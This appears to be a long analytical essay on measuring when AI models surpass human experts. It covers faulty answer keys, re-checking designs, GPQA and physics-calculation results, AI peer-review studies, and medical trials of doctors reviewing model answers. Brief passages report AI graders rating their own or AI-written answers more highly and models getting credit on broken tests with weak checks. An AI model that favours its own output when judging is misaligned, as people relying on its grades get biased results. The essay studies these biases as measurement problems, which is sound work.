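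Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50, so a perfect model would score only 95%. Suppose also that the model being tested is right 96% of the time, and that the experts repeat 40 of the key's 50 mistakes because they trained in the same tradition as the people who wrote it.

| | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Match the key where it is right (950 questions) | 912 | 874 |
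| Match the key where it is wrong (50 questions) | 0 | 40 |
| Measured score | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Questions actually answered correctly | 960 | 884 |
| True accuracy | 96.0% | 88.4% |

The experts appear slightly ahead when they are really 7.6 points behind. In general,

measured score = (1 − e)p + es

where e is the share of the key that is wrong, p is accuracy on the questions with a sound key, and s is the share of the faulty questions on which someone repeats the key's mistake. The bias can also favour the model, if it learned the key-writers' mistakes from textbooks and the experts know better. Medical statisticians have the same problem with imperfect reference tests. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, show that the comparison can go badly wrong when one test shares the reference's errors and the other does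 not.

A faulty answer key also flattens a trend line. If a model improves from 90% to 99%, its log-odds rise by 2.40. If 5% of the key is wrong and the model never makes the same mistakes as the key, the measured scores are 85.5% and 94.05%, and the log-odds rise by only 0.99, less than half the true gain. Dividing the measured score by 0.95 recovers the true one only if exactly 5% of the key is wrong. If the key's error rate could be between 4% and 6%, a measured 94.05% could mean a true accuracy between 98% and 100%, a range with no upper limit on the log-odds scale.

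Error rates in well-known tests are often higher than 5%. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines. It judged 668 sound, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version. Some faults were ambiguous questions or formatting slips, so these counts overstate the number of wrong answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a narrower check, found physically impossible or incorrect reference answers to 16 of 99 physics questions from the same test. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

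OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. A model that failed all of those tasks could pass at most about 70%, but the best model had reached 80.3%, so it must have passed some broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. A faulty answer key can therefore give credit for wrong answers as well as withhold it from right ones.

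Correcting a test's errors sometimes leaves the ranking of models largely unchanged. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports higher scores but similar rankings after the FrontierMath corrections, while *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found that corrections to a database-query test changed the order substantially. Corrections probably affect comparisons between models and people more, because the two tend to miss different questions.

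### Re-checking disputed answers

Correcting the answer key by re-checking only the questions the model got "wrong" can raise the model's score but never lower it. Suppose a model disagrees with the key on 100 of 1,000 questions, and new experts side with the model on 30 of them. Its score rises from 90% to 93%. But if the model and the key are both wrong on 20 of the other 900, which nobody re-checked, its true accuracy is 91%. In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, advises against re-checking only the disagreements and wants researchers to re-check some of the agreements too.

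The way labels are corrected can make a large difference to how much a model's score changes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because models tended to fail on them. Accepting corrected labels alongside the old ones raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. On a sample where the model also lost credit for matching wrong labels, correction raised its score from 64.3% to 65.3%.

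A fair re-check covers every question where the model, the experts and the answer key do not all agree, plus a random sample of those where they do. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used this design to compare two AI judges, with 163 items that at least one judge got wrong and 20 that both got right. The people who settle the disputes should not have written the key or taken the test, and they should work out their own answer before seeing anyone else's. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), doctors recalculated disputed medical scores using only the patient's details and the question.

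The rule for settling disputes also has to be set in advance. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three dictionary experts review disputed word meanings independently and accepted any answer that at least two of them agreed on. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 questions that had no answer. But a panel of models had chosen which questions to review, so mistakes that the models shared with the answer key would have remained.

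The sample of agreements needs to be fairly big. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) points out that 40 checks without an error are still compatible with an error rate as high as about 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free checks. The re-checker in that case was a second AI model, which could have shared the first one's mistakes. After the checks, researchers should scale up the errors found in the sample to all the agreements, and rescore experts and models with the same corrections.

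### When experts grade answers they could not have produced

The hardest questions may have no answer key other than the experts' own judgment, so a model that is better than its graders loses marks wherever they are wrong. Even a written solution doesn't guarantee correct grading. In TheoPhysEval, a test of physics calculations, several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right.

A model can score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other, though people often treat that rate as a ceiling. Suppose two experts mark answers right or wrong, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors. They agree 82% of the time (81% when both are right and 1% when both are wrong), while a flawless grader would agree with either of them 90% of the time. A model as good as one expert would therefore score about 82%. A model that scores 86% may be better than one expert, or it may have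 learned the experts' habits. To test this, researchers can compare how often the model matches the experts' majority with how often each expert matches the majority of the others. They should then repeat the comparison on questions that a scan or a later event has settled, since only these show who was right.

Low agreement can also mean that the question draws too fine a distinction. Agreement among the three dictionary experts was only 0.537 out of 1 on hard items. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings, people agreed more and models became more accurate.

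Experts in a blind comparison may prefer an answer for reasons other than correctness. A law professor choosing between unlabelled answers may be rewarding clarity, and a doctor scoring against a rubric may be rewarding completeness. A study can check for this by including pairs in which one answer is known to be right and the other is well written but wrong. If experts pick the right answer 95% of the time, their preferences are good evidence of correctness, but if they pick it only 60% of the time, their preferences are weak evidence.

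Length and style can sway a grader too. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reviews studies in which AI graders favoured longer answers, or changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. Experts are probably swayed too. Researchers can test either kind of grader with a short and a long version of an answer that make the same claims, and count how often the verdict changes. They also need to measure how often it changes when nothing about the test has changed. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), rewording an AI grader's instructions changed 4% to 6% of its verdicts, but rerunning the original instructions changed 5.5%.

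AI graders may also favour text written by AI. *UDA* (2025) found that some models rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other AI judges did, and others up to 38% lower. But comparing AI judges with each other doesn't reveal preferences they all share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports such a shared preference, with no detectable extra preference for a judge's own model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares the AI judge's verdict with a trusted one.

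A fair comparison between experts and models requires hiding who wrote each answer, then checking how often the grader approves wrong answers from each group and how often it approves right ones. Suppose it approves 30% of the models' wrong answers and 15% of the experts'. If both groups are right 80% of the time and the grader approves every right answer, the models will score 86% and the experts 83%.

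### What a data point must record

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should report about tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Much of it applies here. To be usable on a trend line, a data point needs:

- the field, the test and its version, the number of questions and how they were chosen
- which of the three crossovers it bears on and, for review, how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong
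- who the experts were, how the researchers recruited and paid them, how many answered each question, and whether the score is an average, a majority or a best attempt
- the time, tools and AI help that each side had
- the exact model version, its release date, the date of the test, and its settings and token limit
- where the answer key came from, what share of it is probably wrong, and how anyone re-checked it
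- who or what graded the answers, whether they knew who wrote them, and how often graders agreed
- raw counts and a margin of error for both sides

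## Science questions, research calculations and manuscript review

Science has an unusually good record of when models overtook experts, mainly because of GPQA. David Rein and colleagues built it by having specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write 448 multiple-choice questions that an outsider could not answer by searching the web. Experts who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with full use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

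LabIndex notes that the experts' score rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. That figure is closer to what the experts knew, but an expert who slips while grading still gives the wrong grade, so the 65% is the better guide to what one expert delivers in one attempt.

### When models passed the experts on GPQA

Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, the test's 198 hardest questions. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates to answer these questions, and its *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 was the first model to beat them. The experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

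The choice of baseline can move the answering crossover by up to eight months. LabIndex gives 81.3% as the accuracy of the original expert checkers on Diamond, though the selection of questions inflated that score. No model in the series below beats it until February 2025. One model had already matched the 65% baseline in June 2024, although that baseline comes from the full, easier set. The crossover may also have come later in chemistry and biology, because o1 scored 93% in physics and so must have scored below 78% on the other two subjects combined.

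The Claude scores in the table come from Keenable's *Claude’s highest reported GPQA score rose 59.4 points in 27 months*. Most of the later scores come from AI Stats, There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The last score comes from an Epoch AI test listed by LLM Reference.

| Date | Model | Score on GPQA Diamond | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | *Sanity Checks* |
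| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | Keenable |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | Keenable |
| September 2024 | o1 | 78% | Human Progress |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.8% | Keenable |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% | AI Stats |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% | There's An AI For That |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% | There's An AI For That |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |
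| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.4% | LLM Reference |

Test settings changed over these three years, so small differences between rows mean little. The scores in the last few rows are also close to the ceiling. A model scoring 96.4% misses about seven of the 198 questions, and the margin of error is nearly three points either way. Epoch AI has estimated that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If so, a model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would average about 94%. Models now score higher than that, so either fewer questions are invalid or models have learned some of the answer key's mistakes. Any trend fitted to these scores should probably give those from 2026 less weight.

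Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started much lower. Phan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the exam, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and 64.5% for Claude Fable 5 in June, both with tools such as web search. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of this rise comes from the tools. The first scores were also low partly because the exam's makers kept questions that the leading models of the time got wrong.

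Nobody can say when models overtake experts at answering this exam's questions, because it has no expert score comparable to GPQA's. The questions cover so many narrow subjects that any one specialist could attempt only a few of them. The people who wrote the questions can't supply the baseline because they already know the intended answers. A fair baseline would need several outside specialists for each subject. It would also need a sound answer key first, since checkers have found faults in a large share of the questions.

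### Research calculations

Working scientists more often face a calculation whose answer nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 of these from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. Many of the problems adapt a calculation from the contributor's own recent paper. One, for example, is to work out the four-dimensional version of a published result about black holes in five dimensions. That calculation took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

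The researchers turned every answer into hard-to-guess numbers so that grading would not depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning. Each AI agent could search the literature and run code, but got no hints from people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46, and a smaller open-weight model from DeepSeek got 27. Each agent attempted the full set only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true accuracy from about 90% to nearly 100%. No agent solved the problem Astra missed. It asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution relies on a loose reading of the question.

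Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer turned out to be right in each of those cases.

The specialists had set these problems themselves, with their own notes and code and no time limit, and some had used AI tools. If three of their 50 original solutions were wrong, their accuracy was 94%, compared with Astra's 98%. A physicist who replaced Astra's answer with the specialist's wherever the two differed would then have made the results worse. The true number of expert errors could be higher, because nobody would have noticed a mistake that Astra shared.

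The evidence on the judging crossover is less clear. The model's answers were marked against the specialists' own solutions, which led to several right answers being marked wrong. But when a disagreement prompted the specialists to look again, they could find their own mistakes and recognise that the model was right. This suggests that comparing a strong model's answer with an expert's own solution is no longer a safe way to grade it, but a careful second look by the expert still can be. Astra did not mark a mixed set of right and wrong solutions in the study, and a model that solves a problem correctly might still overlook an error in someone else's working. The results therefore do not show whether Astra is a better judge than the specialists.

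A wider audit found the same problem with expert-made tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check questions in their own subfields from six physics tests. On the three tests drawn from existing exercises and exams, the auditors traced 148 of 152 apparent model errors to the question, the answer key or the automatic grader. One grader gave no marks for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. The auditors also had to repair 29 of the 50 questions in a set of advanced condensed-matter problems written by experts.

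Some of the resulting gains are probably overstated, because for four of the tests, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The result for CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, is more convincing because the auditors did not select questions based on whether the model had failed them. They covered 56 of the 70 challenges and derived their own solutions. Sol had scored 32.3% on all 70 by the official method. On the 56, it scored 82.6% under the new solutions and grading with the original wording, and 87.5% after repairs and two exclusions.

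### Reviewing manuscripts

Checking calculations is a small part of how scientists judge each other's work. In peer review, researchers in the same field read a draft paper and list its faults, either to help the authors or to help a journal decide whether to publish it. There is usually no set of correct answers to check their judgments against.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with human reviewers working under good conditions, using 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on papers before submission to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the experts and no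 tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search.

The main judge was another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which compared the two reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and use of sources. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times (Dolan, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, 2026). The AI review won in 132 of 134 pairs, and in the other two the verdict changed with the order, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

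To check that GPT-5.5 was not simply favouring AI-written text, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also compared reviews of similar length. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their lead in both checks. Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI, and chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 comparisons. Even if we treat the 30 comparisons as independent, the true rate of preference for the AI reviews could be from about 70% to 95%.

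The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell which review looked more useful but often could not tell whether its criticisms were true. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields and that almost all the papers were quantitative.

The factual check is therefore more informative about accuracy. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. For the version without web search, EconoTimes reports 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%), compared with 152 in 956 for the human reviews (15.9%). A claim counted as an error if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claims that the manuscript could not settle counted toward the total but not as errors.

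### A study in which specialists judged each criticism

Five months earlier, a study with more demanding judges had found the opposite on factual accuracy. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields, all from *Nature* and its sister journals. They marked whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it mattered and had enough evidence behind it. The table gives averages across papers. "Top-rated" and "lowest-rated" refer to the official reviewers whom the scientist marking each paper chose as best and worst.

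| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated person | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated person | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but its correct points were more often important. Its percentages were probably improved by a limit of five criticisms per paper for the models, while people had no limit and made a median of seven. The top-rated people received 544 fully positive marks and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would have got more good advice from the best person, but also more advice that wasn't worth having.

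The specialists' marks are uncertain. When two of them marked the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time. But most criticisms were correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. The specialists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong, so the six-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the best person is less certain.

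### Why the comparisons disagree

The studies differ most in what they counted as an error. Kim and colleagues found that the models' incorrect criticisms came mostly from a weak grasp of a subfield's methods, losing track of long papers with many files, and treating minor issues as serious. A manuscript often contains nothing that contradicts a mistaken remark about normal practice in the field, so King and Worthington's check would have counted such a remark as unverifiable, while a specialist would have marked it wrong. The check is good at finding misreadings of the paper, and models now plausibly misread papers less than busy people do.

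The human standard also differed. King and Worthington compared the AI with whichever expert had reviewed the paper, while the 92.3% is the score of the top-rated of up to three human reviewers. The midpoint between the top-rated and lowest-rated reviewers' scores is 85.7%, almost the same as GPT-5.2's score. King and Worthington also used a later model, and the papers in their study were mostly from the social sciences, while many of the *Nature*-family papers had large amounts of code and supplementary material.

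Comparisons at medical journals have also had mixed results. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal with reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two editors who did not know which reviews were by AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. But when Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. *Just Ask the Model* adds that the AI reviews focused less on interpretation and originality.

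These results are easier to reconcile if a review's overall quality is separate from the variety of its points. Editors in the cardiology and Harvard studies scored whole reviews, which favours thorough, clearly written ones, while the *BMJ Open* study looked at the range of points. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found both patterns in one set of papers, where AI reviews could score highly overall but fail to match the substantive concerns people had raised.

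Kim and colleagues measured how much reviewers' criticisms overlap. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same point in only 46% of cases. An editor who replaced a whole panel with models would lose much of the panel's range of criticism. Adding one model to a human panel looks much better, since no person had raised 26% of the AI criticisms, and the specialists judged about four-fifths of those correct. The AAAI-26 conference on AI did something similar when it added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

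### How far each crossover has come in science

The answering crossover has passed for questions with a definite answer. For doctoral-level multiple-choice questions, the best single date is September 2024. For calculations in theoretical physics, it had probably passed by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It may have passed earlier, but nobody ran the same problems on older models. The only human comparison is with the people who set the problems. Chandra and colleagues say, based on experience and conversations rather than measurement, that agents are still poor at choosing which problems are worth solving and at changing direction when one proves too hard. A crossover in this kind of scientific taste would be hard to date because there is no obvious answer key.

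The evidence supports only a rough estimate of the judging crossover. By late 2026, models had probably overtaken a typical paid reviewer at spotting faults in a social science draft, but there is no good evidence that their criticisms were more accurate than the best specialist's. Agreement with journals' decisions would be a poor test. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Researchers could instead plant known errors in manuscripts and count how many the models and reviewers each find, and how many sound passages each wrongly criticise.

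None of these studies measured the review crossover, which would require scoring a model's answers before and after expert review. Their accuracy figures do indicate how good a reviewer would have to be. At 96.4% on GPQA Diamond, a model gives about 27 right answers for every wrong one. An expert who corrected half of its errors would still lower its overall accuracy by changing 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Experts who score about 70% unaided would have to defer to the model in almost every disagreement to avoid making its answers worse, so their review probably no longer raises accuracy on such questions.

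How much an expert reviewer can improve research calculations depends on the model. Some of the weaker agents' mistakes in TheoPhysEval would have been obvious to an expert, such as using a five-dimensional formula in a four-dimensional problem. Chandra and colleagues expect a researcher's feedback to raise even the weakest agents' accuracy substantially, but did not test this. Opus 5.5's mistakes were subtler, such as a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges. An expert reviewing a stronger model therefore has fewer errors to find, and they are harder to spot.

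## Medicine from diagnosis to image reading

Medical researchers have run a kind of experiment that is missing in science, in which experts answer a question, see a model's answer and then answer again. When a study also reports how often the model was right by itself, we can work out whether the doctors' final answers were more or less accurate than the model's. Nearly all of these experiments used written cases or stored images, so their results may not carry over to patients in a clinic.

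### How models caught up with doctors

Early comparisons favoured specialists. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* (Berghea, Berghea and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 83 studies by Takita and colleagues. The models' average diagnostic accuracy was 52.1%, about the same as that of non-expert doctors and 15.8 percentage points below that of experts. About three-quarters of the studies had a high risk of bias, according to *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026). The average also combines models of very different ability, so it reflects early performance and is a poor guide to current models.

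In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave doctors written cases and randomly assigned some access to GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only the usual reference works scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suspected that the doctors did not know how to prompt it well.

A second trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, took up that suggestion and gave the same cases to 70 doctors, nearly all of them in internal medicine. The team built a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the doctor's, listed where the two disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the model's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The cases and the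 model's own scores were much the same as in 2024, so the improvement probably came from the way doctors and model worked together. The doctors were also more used to chatbots, as only 8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

The model alone had a mean score of 87% and a median of 89.5%, which the paper's abstract gives as 90%. These scores come from only 30 responses, and the difference from the aided doctors was not statistically significant. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the doctors lowered the model's accuracy slightly or left it unchanged. We also can't calculate c and h from it, because the graders awarded partial credit on a 19-point scale.

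The order of work also affected the model's answers. In a sample of cases where the doctor had answered first, all three of her diagnoses reappeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of clinicians' notes on 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 published hospital cases. Notes from an imagined clinician who had missed the right diagnosis made the models less likely to list it, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o. Some newer models with more time to reason barely changed. A doctor can therefore make a model less accurate before she has reviewed anything, and c and h don't capture that effect.

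By 2026 models were also outscoring physicians on broader tests. On *HealthBench Professional*, released in April, physicians scored 43.7 and the best system scored 59.0. An AI grader scored the answers against written rubrics, so some of the gap could reflect more thorough answers or a grader bias toward AI-written text.

Nkansah and colleagues ran 150 simulated consultations in Polish, in which doctors and models had to decide for themselves what to ask. Eight doctors, three of them still in training, gave the right main diagnosis in 57.0% of cases. Four general-purpose models were right in between 66.7% and 78.7% of cases, and Doctorina, a specialised system, in 82.0%. The company that makes Doctorina ran the study, which is a reason for caution about Doctorina's score, but less so about the other models' scores. All five AI systems were wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those every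 doctor who saw the case was also wrong, which hints that doctors could have corrected few of these shared errors.

### What 46 dermatology doctors added to a model's answers

The fullest data on review come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Twenty of the doctors had at least ten years' experience after residency. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw an answer from Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital could run on its own computers, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, then kept or changed their own.

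The 46 doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of these doctors, 37 improved and one got worse. These figures compare the doctors only with themselves.

Comparing the doctors with the model requires a calculation from the paper's counts. Of the 736 decisions, the doctors were right at first on 521 (498 stayed right and 23 became wrong) and wrong on 215 (110 became right and 105 stayed wrong). The paper also reports 171 decisions on which the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, and 48 on which the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctor's first answer and the model's were therefore both right on 521 − 48 = 473 decisions and both wrong on 215 − 171 = 44. The table shows how many decisions in each group ended up right.

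| | Doctor right at first | Doctor wrong at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 467 of 473 | 110 of 171 | 577 of 644 |
| Model wrong | 31 of 48 | 0 of 44 | 31 of 92 |
| Total | 498 of 521 | 110 of 215 | 608 of 736 |

The model was right on 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Reviewers corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers, so c was 33.7%, and changed 67 of its 644 right answers to wrong ones, so h was 10.4%. The break-even point was 0.337 / (0.337 + 0.104), or about 76%, well below the model's accuracy. Review reduced the number of right answers from 644 to 608, a drop of 4.9 percentage points.

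The model's accuracy also comes to 87.5% from another set of figures in the paper. Three doctors each rated the passages for 192 of the questions. At least two of them found a supporting passage for 154 of these questions (80.2%), and the model was right on 92.9% of those. It was right on 65.8% of the other 38, for a total of 168 right out of 192.

If we treat the decisions as independent, the break-even point could be between about 69% and 82%. The true range is wider because the same doctors and questions appear more than once, but the model's accuracy would probably still be above it.

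The table also shows that in 61 of the 67 reversals, the doctor had the wrong answer, saw the right one and did not adopt it. Automation bias accounted for less of the loss. The doctors gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one 17 times. If they had never done so, 625 decisions would have been right, still 19 fewer than the model got right alone. To match the model without resisting its errors any better, they would have had to adopt its right answer in 146 of the 171 cases instead of 110.

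When a doctor and the model both started out wrong, the doctor never found the right answer. All 31 corrections came from doctors who already knew the answer and stuck to it. Doctors found no errors by reviewing the model's answer and its sources that they would have missed by answering the question themselves.

The supporting passages made doctors more willing to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. When doctors thought a passage supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. Letting doctors overrule the model only when its sources looked weak would not have helped either. In the 75 such cases where exactly one of the two was right, the model was right in 50, while the doctors' final answers were right in 40.

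Unaided, these doctors were right 70.8% of the time, and their break-even point was about 76%. Their review would therefore have stopped helping once the model was about five points more accurate than they were. This gap would be somewhat wider if c was higher for weaker models.

Some features of the study probably favoured the model. The questions came from exam collections, and Chanda and colleagues kept only those for which the search system rated the evidence it found as sufficient, less than half of the total. The doctors could not use other sources. Looking things up might have improved their answers, but the extra time would have added to the cost of the review. On the other hand, Llama-4 Scout was far from the best model available. GPT-5, with the same search system, scored 93.0% on the wider set of questions.

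### Pathology, hoarseness and kidney disease

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists read 658 lung cases with and without a specialised image model, four weeks apart and in random order. With the model, the pathologists worked faster and their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, so the model alone was 97.7% accurate. The pathologists would have been about six points more accurate if they had accepted every prediction.

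The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120 readings and gave the model's wrong answer in 93. That count overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model. Only 12 had changed from right to wrong. The pathologists and the model mostly erred on the same cases. The correction rate is also based on only 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists.

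In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 32 clinicians a harder task. The clinicians had to choose the cause of a patient's hoarseness from seven categories, using voice recordings and basic information, before anyone had looked at the larynx. One to two weeks later they repeated the task with the model's suggestion, and their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. The model was right for 71.4% of the patients and in 67.0% of the 800 assessments. These figures differ because some patients were assessed by more clinicians than others.

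The clinicians ended up right in 29.9% of the assessments where the model was wrong, and wrong in 30.0% of those where it was right. These two rates, c and h, are almost equal, so the break-even point is about 50%. When the clinicians departed from the model's answer, they did about as well as they would have if they couldn't tell when it was wrong, and review lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points.

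| | Unaided | After seeing the model's answer | Model alone | Correction rate | Reversal rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, skin | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 34% | 10% | 76% |
| Guo and colleagues, lung | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% | 22% | 7% | 76% |
| Hou and colleagues, larynx | 49.8% | 56.8% | 67.0% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

The rates and break-even points in the table are calculated from the published figures. The break-even point for lung pathology is lower than the pathologists' own accuracy, which would be odd if c were fixed. But c was probably much higher for earlier, weaker models, because a model that is right 97.7% of the time has only hard errors left. The break-even point is good evidence that review reduced accuracy in 2026, but it doesn't show how accurate a model had to be before review began to have that effect.

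In nephrology, the gap between doctors using AI and AI alone was even larger. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult cases to 97 participants, three-quarters of them nephrologists. Participants listed the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with GPT-5's suggestions. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time. There was almost no sign of automation bias, as only one of 69 initially correct responses became wrong after a bad suggestion. But when participants were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they changed to the right answer in only 85 of 178 cases.

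Experiments with planted errors seem to show the opposite. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half received accurate advice on six cases and scored 84.9%. The others received flawed advice on three of the six and scored 73.3%. In an American study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions lowered 457 clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points.

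The two groups of results are compatible. Doctors clearly follow bad advice when planted errors make a model wrong half the time or wrong in a systematic way. When the model is right nine times in ten, doctors have far more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. In the skin and kidney studies, most of the accuracy that doctors lost came from rejecting right answers.

### Where doctors may still add something

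Breast screening offers the best evidence from real patients. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results of a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though chance could explain this.

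The trial strongly supports giving radiologists AI, but it is weaker evidence for keeping them as reviewers, because no group of women had their images read by AI alone. The results are equally consistent with radiologists improving on the AI and with radiologists making its results worse, as the pathologists did.

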